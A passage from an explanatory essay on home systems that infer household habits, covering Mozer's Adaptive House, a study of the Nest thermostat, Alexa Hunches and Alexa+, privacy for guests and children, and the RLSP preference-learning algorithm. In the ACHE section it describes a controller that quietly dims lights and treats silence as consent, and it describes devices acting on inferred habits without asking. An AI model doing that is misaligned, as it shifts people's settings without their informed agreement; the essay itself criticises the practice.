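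Sezer and colleagues defined a ritual for their participants as actions performed in a prescribed order to achieve a desired outcome. This definition is broader than the one Fiese and colleagues use because it does not require symbolic meaning. Participants also decided for themselves what counted. A family dinner was the most common ritual on New Year's Eve and at Easter, but many families who reported no ritual presumably ate dinner together too, so a camera in the dining room would record much the same event in both kinds of home.

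A family may still care a lot about the details of its own ritual. Medical Xpress (2020) reported on experiments in which changes to more ritualistic activities provoked stronger moral outrage, and people resisted even minor changes. A family that eats ham at Easter might enjoy the day no more than one that hunts for eggs, but neither would necessarily be happy to swap. This line of research warrants some caution. Francesca Gino, a co-author of those experiments and of the lemonade and holiday papers, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct.

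Details can also be hard to interpret from a recording. One participant in the Christmas study described opening presents in order of age, from oldest to youngest one year and from youngest to oldest the next. After one Christmas, an assistant would learn the wrong rule for the next, and after a second it might decide that the order did not matter. The family could quickly explain the rule if asked, but they might find it harder to say why they follow it. Sezer said in Scientific American's *Family Traditions Boost Happiness* that people do not know why they perform some of their rituals.

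## The Adaptive House: a home that learned from its owner

The families who automated their homes for the Sabbath had to decide in advance what each light should do. In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tried to make his own house work this out by observing him, years before the Nest thermostat went on sale with a similar idea. *The Neural Network House* (1998) argued that home automation had never caught on partly because somebody has to program it, and most people don't even want to program a video recorder.

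The building was a three-room schoolhouse from 1905, near Boulder, with ceilings 13 to 25 feet high. A renovation in 1992 added nearly five miles of cable for the sensors. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier report more than 75 sensors and controls in *The Neurothermostat*. The sensors recorded each room's temperature, light, sound and movement, whether its doors and windows were open, and how the occupant had set the lights, fans and thermostat. The computer could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, two space heaters, the water heater and the furnace.

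### From sensors to switches

Mozer called the control system ACHE, short for "adaptive control of home environments". Lighting, air heating, water heating and ventilation each had their own version of it, and all four worked the same way.

ACHE starts by working out which rooms are occupied. Motion detectors miss a person who is sitting still, so ACHE treats a room as occupied until something moves in a neighbouring room that had been empty. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, then forecast things like whether anyone will be home in two hours or how much hot water the household will use. ACHE uses these forecasts to choose a setpoint, a target such as a temperature or a brightness. Finally, it chooses which devices to use to reach the target, such as the furnace or just a fan that pushes warm air down from the ceiling.

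Mozer separated choosing a target from choosing a device because only the target depends on what people like. If someone new moved in, ACHE would have to relearn the targets but could keep what it had learned about the furnace.

Lighting was difficult because people want light as soon as they enter a room, and the equipment responded slowly. *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, a set of lecture slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, describes the team's solution, a neural network that predicted four times a second which rooms someone would enter within the next two seconds. It learned from its own mistakes, without anyone labelling the data. The program recorded a miss when someone entered a room it hadn't predicted, and a false alarm when nobody entered a room it had predicted. It retrained after every 200 new examples.

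The speed of lighting control also made learning harder. A controller that makes five decisions a second makes 3,000 in ten minutes, so when somebody reaches for the switch, it is hard to tell which decision was wrong. ACHE therefore made a lighting decision only when something happened, such as a person entering a room or the daylight changing, and treated the time until the next event as a single step. Tolmie and colleagues later suggested that designers look for similar moments, the "nodal" events of a household's day, but they were interested in what an event means to the family, while ACHE only detected that something had changed.

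### What a correction costs

ACHE had to keep its owner comfortable and save energy. Either would have been easy alone, since it could have held the house at 70°F all day or turned everything off. To combine them, Mozer had the program minimise a long-run average cost:

J = the expected average, over all future time steps *t*, of d(x_t) + e(u_t)

Here x_t is the state of the house at step *t*, d is the discomfort that state causes, u_t is the control decision, and e is the cost of the energy that decision uses. Copying the owner's settings would not have worked, because a program that learns to reproduce them doesn't account for the energy bill.

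The energy cost came from the utility's prices, but ACHE could not measure discomfort directly, so it inferred it from manual corrections. If Mozer changed a setting by hand, the program treated this as evidence that its own choice had made him uncomfortable, and added a cost. For lighting, Mozer and colleagues set this cost at 1 cent for each device he adjusted, while electricity cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

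Suppose a bank of lamps uses 100 watts at full brightness and 50 watts when dimmed, and Mozer will spend an hour in the room. Full brightness costs 0.72 cents, and dim light costs 0.36 cents if he accepts it. If the lamps start dim and he turns them up straight away, the hour costs 0.72 cents in electricity and 1 cent in discomfort, a total of 1.72 cents. If there is an 80% chance that he turns them up, starting dim costs an average of 0.8 × 1.72 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 1.45 cents, about twice as much as full brightness. If the chance is 20%, starting dim costs an average of 0.63 cents, which is less than full brightness. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 26%. For a three-hour stay, that figure rises to 52%, because dim light can save three times as much electricity and a correction still adds only 1 cent in discomfort.

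ACHE used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action costs in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every attempt, so it did not have to calculate these chances explicitly. At first it assumed that the owner had no preference, so it left the light off. When he turned it on, the program raised its estimate of the cost of darkness above the cost of electricity, and on his next visit it tried the lowest brightness. If he turned that up, it tried a higher level the time after. According to Mozer, the program needed only three or four visits to learn the owner's preference.

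The program also tested him by occasionally choosing a light level slightly below the one it rated best. If he did not object, it rated that level more favorably, and eventually the dimmer setting would become its normal choice. This is an easy way to find out how little light someone will accept, but it treats silence as consent. In a home that keeps the Sabbath, a controller that ran these tests on Friday nights could lower the lights week after week without anyone correcting it.

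### The heating comparison

ACHE's heating controller, the Neurothermostat, has the best published numbers of any part of the system. Heating needs forecasts because houses warm up slowly. According to Mozer and colleagues' figures for the building and its furnace, warming the house from 18°C to 22.5°C on a freezing day takes almost an hour. In their experiments, the controller decided every ten minutes whether to run the furnace. It compared possible sequences of twelve such decisions, covering the next two hours, and picked the one with the lowest expected cost. It then carried out only the first decision and planned again ten minutes later.

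For this, the team needed a price for being cold, which they called "misery". They assumed that someone who earns $28 an hour and spends a day in a house 5°C too cold loses between one and three hours of productive work. Temperatures within 1°C of the target cost nothing, and beyond that the cost grows with the square of the difference:

misery per hour at home = (28 × hours of work lost ÷ 24) × (degrees outside the comfortable range)² ÷ 25

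At 5°C below the target, a person is 4°C outside the comfortable range. If the loss is one hour of work, each hour at that temperature costs about 75 cents, slightly more than the 71 cents an hour of running the furnace cost. If the loss is three hours, it costs $2.24. The formula sets misery to zero whenever the house is empty, so it would not suit a household with a cat.

The researchers tested the controller in a simulation, using a real eight-month record, starting in September 1994, of when the house's only resident was in or out. Three times, they trained the program on five months of the record and tested it on the next month. The simulated weather stayed at 0°C, and the simulated occupant always wanted 22.5°C.

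| Heating policy | Daily cost, one hour of work lost | Daily cost, three hours lost | Fuel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 | At most $6.77 in the one-hour case |
| Constant 22.5°C | $7.85 | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5°C when occupied, 18°C when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 | About $6.90 |
| Timer: 18°C during the average absence for that weekday | $8.12 | $9.74 | About $7.30 |

The fuel figures for the three conventional policies can be calculated from the totals. Tripling the price of misery does not change how much fuel a fixed policy burns, so the difference between its two totals is twice the misery cost in the one-hour case. Mozer and colleagues warn that their result concerns the combined cost, and that anyone who only wants to save energy can turn the furnace off. But by this arithmetic, the Neurothermostat also burned less fuel than any of the alternatives at the lower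 price of misery.

The timer did worse than never turning the heating down. It worked from average hours, so it probably heated an empty house when the resident was late and left it cold when he was early. Any assistant that reduces a routine to its usual time risks similar errors. The Neurothermostat could adjust its forecast according to whether he was home and how much he had been home in recent hours and on recent days.

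The Neurothermostat beat all three alternatives even for simulated residents with the least regular schedules. The researchers ran the simulations because people often told them that their lives were too irregular to predict. For the most regular schedules, the program's prediction error was 2% of what it would have been if it had assumed that nothing would change. For the least regular, it was 74%. Even an irregular person has some patterns. Mozer's example is that someone who is out at 3 a.m. will probably still be out at 4 a.m.

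Mozer, Dodier and colleagues ask in *The Adaptive House*, another set of slides, whether "a simple rule-based system" would "do 99% of the job". In the heating simulation, the best simple rule cost about 11% more than the Neurothermostat. The best rule was the occupancy rule when discomfort was assigned a low cost and a constant temperature when it was assigned a high one, so a household would have to know how much it minded the cold before choosing. For lighting, the slides give about three months of discomfort and energy costs from the real house, logged only between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., but don't compare them with another controller's.

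### Living with ACHE

Don Norman, a cognitive scientist and design critic who had taught Mozer, described the finished house in a 2006 lecture, *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*. Norman said that in the morning, the lights came on as Mozer went to the bathroom and then to the kitchen. When Mozer got up in the evening to go to bed, the house lit the bedroom and turned off the other lights.

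Mozer's behaviour changed too. Norman recounts that when Mozer was still at work at seven in the evening, he would remember that the house had predicted his return and was turning up the heat, and feel he should go home. Jeannette's Ponderings' *Thoughtful Chunk 11* (2011), a blog post about Norman's 2007 book on automation, quotes Norman's verdict that the house "sounds like a real nag". Money had little to do with it, because at the gas price in the heating study, an hour of wasted heat cost at most 71 cents. Knowing about the forecast seems to have been enough to make Mozer feel late. The abstract of a 2005 talk, *The adaptive house*, describes the home as operating "almost transparently to the inhabitants", which may be true of the switches, but Mozer was thinking about the heating while at work.

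Mozer and colleagues include "mutual adaptation" among the lessons of the project, and it complicates matters for any system that learns preferences from behaviour. If a man comes home at six because the heating comes on at half past five, the records show that he keeps regular hours, and the predictions improve even though the program has learned nothing more about when he would like to come home. Ashley, the Taiwanese mother who gave in over the water heater, also ended up with a regular habit that she hadn't wanted. This problem probably didn't affect the 1994–95 recordings used in the heating comparison, since Mozer was still describing only simulations of the heating controller in 1998.

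The slides also recommend helping occupants make informed decisions, for example by telling them what will happen if they turn up the thermostat. This would make their corrections more useful to ACHE. A person who turns up the heat knows that they are cold but probably not what the extra warmth will cost, so the correction reflects only half of the trade-off. If they know the cost and turn it up anyway, the correction is better evidence of how they weigh comfort against money. Mozer also considered setting the monetary value of discomfort by observing, over several months, how much occupants were willing to pay for gas and electricity, though this would work only if they looked at their bills.

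Another lesson, "Hide the interface", seems to conflict with this one. A house can follow both if it lets people keep using ordinary switches and explains its actions when an explanation would change what they do. Petersen's objection to homes that learn silently applies mainly to a house that hides the interface and explains nothing.

### A designer as his own test subject

The slides describe ACHE as "on balance a win", even as a prototype, and say that daily experience of it was critical for evaluation. Because of that experience, the researchers had to deal with questions they could have avoided in a demonstration, such as how the system should behave on its first day and how many weeks of history it should use.

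Mozer was an unusually forgiving occupant, though. Norman said the house was fine for someone who loved neural networks and could turn each irritation into part of a paper, but he doubted it would suit anyone else. Mozer also knew that the program learned from every touch of a switch. Most people adjust a lamp without considering this, and they may not correct a mistake that is easier to ignore. Mozer's experience shows that a person could live with such a system, and it revealed faults that a simulation would have missed, but we can infer very little from it about how many other people would have kept the system on.

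Mozer also lived alone, and parts of the design depended on it. Suppose one of two people in the living room goes into the empty kitchen. Taken literally, ACHE's rule about movement in a neighbouring room would mark the living room as empty, and the light might go off while the other person is still reading. Better sensors could fix that, but they couldn't settle a disagreement about how bright the room should be. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang (2014), in *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes*, give Mozer's house as an example of an approach that could work well for one person with consistent routines. With several people, they argue, the data become a "mixed message", and the home may suit none of them.

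They suggest having a new device at first only report what it would have done, so that the household can correct it and gradually give it more freedom. ACHE instead learned by acting and waiting for complaints. That is reasonable for a lamp, because anyone can undo a mistake at the switch, but it would be a bad way to learn which cup a family wants to keep, because a mistake could be permanent.

### Beyond comfort and energy

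Mozer decided beforehand that comfort and energy mattered, and ACHE learned how much light or heat satisfied its owner, but not what its owner valued in general. It would treat any use of a switch as a sign of discomfort, whatever the reason. Mennicken and colleagues, for instance, found people in smart homes who wanted to turn off the automatic sprinklers so that their children would have the job of watering. A controller built like ACHE would probably infer that the garden needed less water.

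Some researchers had different aims. In *Living with Tableau Machine*, Pousman, Romero and colleagues (2008) built a system that interprets and reflects the life of a household, to explore the parts of home life unrelated to getting tasks done. Norman preferred the work of another former student, Abigail Sellen, whose group at Microsoft in Cambridge made a digital noticeboard for the home. A father could send it a message asking for a lift from the station, and whoever went to fetch him would write that on the board so that nobody else set out. The family used the board to coordinate, much as the households in Crabtree and Rodden's study used letters on the kitchen table, and the board did not predict anything.

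A noticeboard does not replace ACHE, because it cannot turn on the heating before anyone gets home. But ACHE's single price for a correction is a serious weakness for routines that carry meaning. If a family turned off the dining-room lights to bring in a birthday cake, the person carrying it might well trigger the lights, because ACHE makes a new lighting decision when someone enters a room. Somebody would switch them off again, and the program would add 1 cent for each bank of lights, the same as if a lamp had been slightly too bright on an ordinary day. Mozer could have set a higher price for birthdays, but the program would have needed a way to detect them.

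## The Nest thermostat and Alexa's Hunches: products that act on inferred habits

Mozer had designed the program that ran his house, but buyers of the Nest, a learning thermostat that went on sale in October 2011, had to guess how it learned. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning, and it cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) describe how 19 households used the Nest. They interviewed 23 people between February and September 2012. Ten of the 23 also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. These ten also sent screenshots of the schedule the Nest had built.

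### How the Nest built a schedule

The Nest thermostat's Auto-Schedule feature recorded the temperature changes people made, produced a schedule after about a week and kept revising it as they made more. Owners could edit the schedule or switch the feature off. Another feature, Auto-Away, used a motion sensor in the thermostat. If the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the Nest switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty home.

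Both features were much simpler than Mozer's system, which had sensors in every room and weighed comfort against the price of energy. The Nest learned people's preferences only from their changes to the temperature setting. The manufacturer did not publish the details of the algorithm, but several participants concluded that it just memorised what they had done. One described his Nest's schedule as "probably more crazy and detailed" than it needed to be, and another deleted all the small changes from his.

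A schedule learned from people's adjustments also reflects how much they care about the energy bill when they make them, which is often very little. Several participants said that they put comfort before saving energy. The Nest's phone and web apps made that easy, and one man used to turn up the heat from an iPad before he got out of bed. Another participant had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the setting. If that thermostat had been able to learn, it would have treated her lack of adjustments as satisfaction with the temperature. With the Nest, she changed the temperature from her phone, and a program would have recorded this as a new preference even though only the controls had changed.

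### The visiting daughter

One participant, a software designer in California, told Yang and Newman in February 2012 that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. He said the Nest assumed "you're going to want to do this every day", and he could not train it otherwise. He also said that it went by the clock, although his family did not "live by the clock".

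The Nest had correctly detected that the family wanted a cooler house, but not that they wanted it only when the daughter was there. It had no way to represent a guest, so it could only attach the new temperature to times of day. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the family's reward depended on something missing from the program's description of the state.

Waiting for more evidence would help less than one might expect. Suppose that 30% of a household's new settings turn out to be permanent and 70% are exceptions, and that one exception in five is still going after five days. On the first day, a new setting has a 30% chance of being permanent. After five days, the chance is

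0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = about 68%

A program that waited five days before learning anything would correctly ignore most exceptions. But if the daughter stayed for a fortnight, it would mistake her visit for a new routine, and each extra day would reinforce the error, because the two look the same until she goes home. The family would also have to repeat every permanent change for five days before the thermostat adopted it.

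Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" for what sounds like the opposite reason. This person had set it to 75°F and wanted it to stay there, at least for that night, but it went back to a different temperature. A thermostat could avoid both faults by treating a change as an instruction for tonight and deciding separately what to do tomorrow. The man with the daughter didn't mind the Nest cooling the house when he told it to, but he objected to what it did on other days.

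People's omissions can mislead a program too. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, also studied 16 people with conventional thermostats. One woman normally turned the heat up from 64°F to 70°F when she came home in winter. She once forgot, and realised only when her husband remarked on the cold for the second day in a row. Those two days would have given a learning thermostat evidence that the couple were happy at 64°F. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they recognise, so her mistake did show something about what she could tolerate, though not about what she preferred.

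Better sensors would have prevented some of these errors. Yang and Newman list several things that the Nest could fairly easily have taken into account, including who was at home, how active they were, and the humidity and temperature outside. They argue that this still would not be enough, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. As an example of what a thermostat would miss, they imagine a woman called Mary who is pregnant and likes to be warm. The real daughter, who was also pregnant, wanted the house cooler, so detecting that a guest was pregnant would not be enough for a program to determine whether to raise or lower the temperature.

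### Working around the thermostat

Most participants were satisfied with the Nest, largely because its controls were much better than those of their old thermostats. Nine people said it learned their settings well enough, while eight said the learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or wanted a constant temperature. People in both groups had to correct the schedule by hand, but they generally left the learning on as long as it did not drastically change their corrections.

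Some users changed their own behaviour to give the thermostat better data. One man adjusted his Nest constantly in the first week "because it was fun to do", and found that the schedule it had learned was erratic. He erased it and started again, changing the temperature no more than three times a day. Months later he deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had saved, and it stopped learning. He never found out why, and thought it was probably his fault. By then he had entered everything on the schedule himself.

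Auto-Away led to stranger behaviour. A software developer in Arizona was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80°F because the Nest had wrongly registered him as out. He turned it down to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours so that it would detect him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning the feature off, but didn't trust it enough to turn it back on. Another man suspected that Auto-Away had stopped working because he had told the Nest "I'm still here" too often. After some months he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement.

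These workarounds make the data harder to interpret. Someone who walks past a sensor every hour is doing so to trigger it, and someone who limits himself to three adjustments a day may be putting up with a temperature he would otherwise change. Both participants acted on theories of how the Nest worked, at least one of which was wrong.

The participants were also unusual. Yang and Newman identified a primary user in each household, generally the person who had bought and installed the thermostat, and 18 of the 19 were men. They tended to be affluent and technically skilled, and many were software developers or designers. If these people could not work out what the Nest was learning, others would probably find it at least as hard. But their enthusiasm may have made the learning look worse than it was, since people who play with a new gadget produce erratic data. One man wondered whether playing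 with his thermostat so much had cost him an extra $300.

The sample also left out many of the people whose habits the Nest was learning, because the researchers interviewed only the primary user in 15 of the 19 households. Other household members often used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat, presumably without thinking that each adjustment might change next week's schedule. One father thought his family set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it before going out, so he set the schedule by hand to keep the Nest from learning from them. As a result, the schedule also left out their preferences.

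It was unclear whether the Nest saved energy. Four of the ten diary households sometimes wasted energy because Auto-Away did not come on when they were out. The savings that participants were confident about came mostly from their own decisions. One man learned from the Nest's record of energy use that he was cooling his home for at least ten hours a day. After he set the thermostat one degree higher, the daily total fell to six or seven hours.

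### Flags, explanations and limited attention

Yang and Newman propose three remedies. Exception flagging is the one that deals directly with the daughter's visit. The system learns from behaviour by default, but people can mark changes it should not learn from. The man could have turned the temperature down, marked the change as an exception, and had his old schedule back when his daughter left.

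In the invented figures above, a flag would help about as much as waiting five days. If the family flags four exceptions out of five, then on its first day an unflagged change has a 68% chance of being permanent. Flagging also works for long visits, where waiting fails. Yang and Newman question whether people know at the time that they are making an exception. Someone who turns up the heat in October may not know whether it is a cold evening or the start of winter. It might be easier to judge afterwards, but then the system has to choose when to ask, and few people want to review last week's thermostat settings.

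Yang and Newman's next proposal, incidental intelligibility, starts from the observation that people want to understand a thermostat only when something has gone wrong. Mozer had already concluded that an adaptive home needs to educate its occupants, and they suggest doing this in small pieces, during things people were going to do anyway. For example, when someone lowers the temperature, the display might add that the thermostat will do the same at this time tomorrow. The message would take a second to read, and this would also be the ideal moment to offer an exception flag. The Nest showed a green leaf when someone chose an efficient temperature, which taught people about energy but not about what the thermostat would do with their choice.

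The last proposal, constrained engagement, means asking people for occasional, thoughtful input without overwhelming them. A home might eventually contain dozens of learning devices, and people who would accept a question from one device would find it unbearable if they all asked. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly got this right, since people enjoyed using it and its energy record led some of them to make deliberate changes.

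But when Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households in August and September 2013, those people had owned the Nest for 12 to 21 months and were using it less often. They had also settled into habits that missed opportunities to save energy. Declining use is a problem for any system that, like Mozer's, takes a lack of corrections as approval. Yang and Newman did not build or test any of the three remedies, so it is unclear how many people would still flag exceptions after a year.

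### Alexa's Hunches

Amazon took a more cautious approach with Hunches, a feature of its voice assistant Alexa that it introduced in the United States in 2018. At first Hunches only made suggestions, and the user had to agree, aloud or by tapping a phone notification, before Alexa acted. TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands* gives the example of a person who says "Goodnight" while a smart light is still on, and Alexa offers to turn it off.

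Amazon later let customers skip this step. *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (Grossman, 2020) explained the change to makers of smart-home devices. Alexa learns from when people talk to it and when they use their devices, which report to Amazon whenever they turn on or off. It uses these patterns to guess whether the household is out or asleep. It can then turn off lights or set the thermostat to the customer's preferred temperature for an empty or sleeping house. If it guesses that everyone is out, it can also put the water heater into its energy-saving mode.

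This is easier than what the Nest attempted, because the customer chooses the temperature for an empty house and the software has to infer only that the house is empty. A wrong guess leaves someone cold for an evening, whereas the Nest's wrong inferences about a family's preferences recurred every day until somebody removed them from the schedule.

Hunches still relies on an assumption about people's purposes. Grossman describes the lights it turns off in an empty house as "accidentally left on". Many are, but a family may leave a lamp on for the dog, or to make burglars think someone is home. Hunches might also turn off a child's night light. It would probably leave on one that stays on every night, because that fits the usual pattern, but not one that the child asks for only after a bad dream.

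Amazon's help pages describe several kinds of action, with different defaults. The Hunches feature as a whole is on by default, according to *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Users can set up automatic actions and choose which kinds to allow, as *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* explains. *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?* and *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches* cover two particular cases.

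| What Alexa does | When | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an action by voice or in the app | When it has a hunch | On by default |
| Adds devices to groups, so that one command controls them all | When their names or typical use suggest that they belong together | On by default |
| Turns lights and other devices on or off | When people seem to be out or asleep | The customer sets up automatic actions |
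| Changes the thermostat | When people seem to be out or asleep | The customer switches on a sleep or away temperature |

Users can turn Hunches off by saying "Disable Hunches" or through the Alexa app. They can also keep the suggestions and choose which automatic actions to allow. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gives a general warning that some automatic actions are on by default. One of these is automatic grouping, which can cause mistakes that take a while to notice. If a couple usually switch on the hall lamp and the bedroom lights together, Alexa might group these lights, and a command to turn off the bedroom would then also turn off the hall lamp, leaving the hall dark for anyone still downstairs.

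Amazon also had to deal with homes where two programs had learned, or been told, different things about the same thermostat. Grossman's solution is to let only one program control it. When a customer lets Hunches control a Honeywell Home thermostat, the thermostat's own schedule turns off, as does its tracking of whether the owner's phone is nearby. If the customer starts to create a schedule in the Honeywell app, the app warns that doing so will disable Hunches. This is very close to incidental intelligibility, since people learn which program is in control just as they are about to change it.

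Amazon's published figures on how often Alexa acts unprompted are weak evidence of how well it infers habits. According to *Alexa Unleashes Personalized Routines, AI Storytelling for Kids and More Smart Home* (2022), Dave Limp, a senior vice president at Amazon, said that nearly a third of smart-home actions began without a person's order, as did around 90% of daily Routines. An Alexa Routine is a set of automated actions that starts when something triggers it, such as a time or a sound. If someone sets a lamp to come on at six every evening, it comes on without an order, but Alexa has not inferred anything. The figures also leave out how often people reversed Alexa's actions.

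### From hunches to Routines under Alexa+

Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, can hold longer conversations and take on more complicated tasks, and it still includes Hunches. According to the FAQ, which covers both versions, a record of how people use their devices allows Alexa to offer "better Hunches and Routine recommendations". A hunch concerns one occasion, such as a light that is on now, whereas a Routine keeps running once someone accepts it.

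Amazon's announcement *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (July 2026) gives the example of a coffee machine that starts brewing when the morning alarm goes off. Alexa can learn a customer's preferences and suggest a Routine like this one. Because Alexa suggests the Routine before running it, the customer can reject a pattern that was only temporary. The suggestion may still be too simple. Someone who wants coffee at seven on a workday may not want the machine to start at four in the morning when they have set an alarm for a flight.

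Amazon says customers who upgrade to Alexa+ use their smart-home devices nearly 50% more in the first month and set up twice as many Routines. These figures are weak evidence of how people will use Alexa+ after a year, because early upgraders are probably keener than most, and the Nest's owners were also most engaged in the first month.

Amazon's descriptions sometimes make it hard to tell how much the system learns by itself. *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes a platform called Omnisense that combines signals from many sensors. It claims that Alexa+ can "learn patterns of the home", such as starting a morning routine when it recognises a particular person. But *What Is Personal Presence Detection with Alexa+?*, an Amazon help page about the same ability, directs customers to create the routine themselves. Alexa then recognises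 the person's face and starts the routine, which is useful but doesn't require it to discover the habit.

The greater change may be that people can now explain their requests in ordinary language. In another of Amazon's examples, a parent tells Alexa+ that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only a cold wash, and it picks the right setting from the machine's 30 options. The parent could include the reason in the request, whereas the Nest's owner had no way to tell the thermostat his. If he could have said "keep it cooler until my daughter goes home", the thermostat would have had the exception, the reason for it and the date it would end. But people would have to think to say this, and they usually leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

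### People who never agreed

The daughter presumably never agreed to take part in her father's heating schedule, but her preference became part of it and stayed there after the occasion for it had passed. This was mostly a nuisance with a thermostat, but an assistant connected to every light, lock and appliance in a home collects far more about the people who happen to be there.

Alexa can collect information about a household's habits without anyone speaking to it. Amazon's FAQ explains that if someone adjusts a connected thermostat by hand, Alexa may receive the new setting, and that Amazon may keep a history of how people use their devices to personalise the service. Customers can view the most recent 30 days of this history in the Alexa app and request older information. Amazon presents it as a way to understand how "members of your household" use the devices. It would help a parent find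 out who keeps leaving the heating on, but it would also help someone check when a partner came home or whether a teenager was up at two in the morning. The British families who looked through their sensor data with Tolmie and colleagues discovered that kind of thing by accident during a research project, whereas Alexa customers can look for it in the app.

The account holder controls the settings and can delete the device history or have it deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. A guest, a lodger or a partner without access to the account would have to ask the account holder to do this. Anyone who can speak to the device might be able to turn Hunches off by saying "Disable Hunches", but they would first have to know that Hunches exists and is on by default.

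If a household chooses automatic deletion, Amazon may delete the record of individual evenings but keep the habits it inferred from them. It may retain aggregated information about how people use their devices over time, and gives two examples: that the thermostat is usually turned down at night, and that a particular light is often on in the evening.

By default, Alexa devices send audio to Amazon only after detecting a wake word or a button press. When a customer joins Alexa+, however, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to somebody else in the room for a request. The device shows a light or another visual sign while recording, but a visitor may not know what the light means. The account holder can delete the recording later.

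Children have somewhat more formal protection, through their parents. In the United States, Amazon needs a parent's permission before it can provide its children's services or finish creating a child's voice profile. A parent can also create a visual profile, a numerical description of the child's face, so that the screen shows suitable content when the camera recognises the child. It is normal for a parent to agree on a small child's behalf, but a fifteen-year-old may have strong views about a device that recognises them.

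Amazon asks customers who set up its emergency helpline to make sure that household members know it is on and understand how it works, mainly to prevent accidental calls. The same advice would suit a system that learns habits. Informing people would at least allow them to object, but it would not amount to consent, because a child or a financially dependent partner may not be in a position to refuse.

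Improving accuracy here can reduce privacy. The most obvious way to keep a thermostat from treating a guest's preferences as the family's is to have it recognise the guest, which means collecting data on her face or voice, and perhaps the reason she likes the house cool. Alexa+ already recognises people who have a visual profile, so the technology is not a major obstacle. An exception flag is cruder, but pressing it reveals only that tonight is unusual. The thermostat would not store the daughter's preference, so her father would have to turn the temperature down again on her next visit.

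## Reading preferences from the state of a room

The Nest and Alexa learn from what people do after the device arrives. A household robot has no such record on its first day, but it can look around. Residents have usually spent years arranging their home to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm.

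"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" gives the example of a woman called Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and does not mention the vase in the way. If the robot's reward function covers only reaching the door, the robot takes the shortest path and breaks the vase. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still whole. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can therefore infer that she has been taking care to avoid it. The robot can infer very little about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

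In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of the same work, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain that the method depends on effort. Someone has to be careful to keep a vase whole, but a vase gets dusty by itself. Almost any set of preferences would lead to a dusty vase, so the dust is not evidence that Alice likes dust. To draw this distinction, the program must already have a model of the world in which dust settles and broken vases do not mend.

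### Simulating the past

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses one observed state instead of recorded behaviour. It describes each state with features, which are numbers such as how many vases are broken. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of features in state s and θ is the list of weights. Learning Alice's preferences means finding θ. If the weight on broken vases is −2, each broken vase subtracts 2 from the reward at every time step, starting when it breaks. The reward depends only on the state of the room, not on who arranged it or how.

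The program also needs a model of how Alice behaves. Shah and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model, which extends the Boltzmann rule from single choices to sequences of choices:

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a)), summed over the possible actions a

π_t(a | s) is the probability that Alice takes action a in state s at time t. Q is the value of that action, which is the reward now plus the expected value of wherever the action leads. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads to state s′. V is the value of being in a state with all its options open, and subtracting it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program calculates these values from the last time step backwards.

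Entropy measures unpredictability, and the equations describe someone who maximises her total reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The entropy is "causal" because each choice can depend on what has already happened but not on what happens later.

With a full recording of Alice's behaviour, the program could look for the weights that make her recorded actions most likely. RLSP has only the final state, s_0, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

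p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(s_−T) × Π π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that starts T steps ago and ends in s_0. The product multiplies the chances of each step in one such sequence. The program then improves θ by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that makes s_0 more likely. That direction is an average over the possible pasts:

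gradient of ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past | s_0, θ) × gradient of ln p(past | θ)

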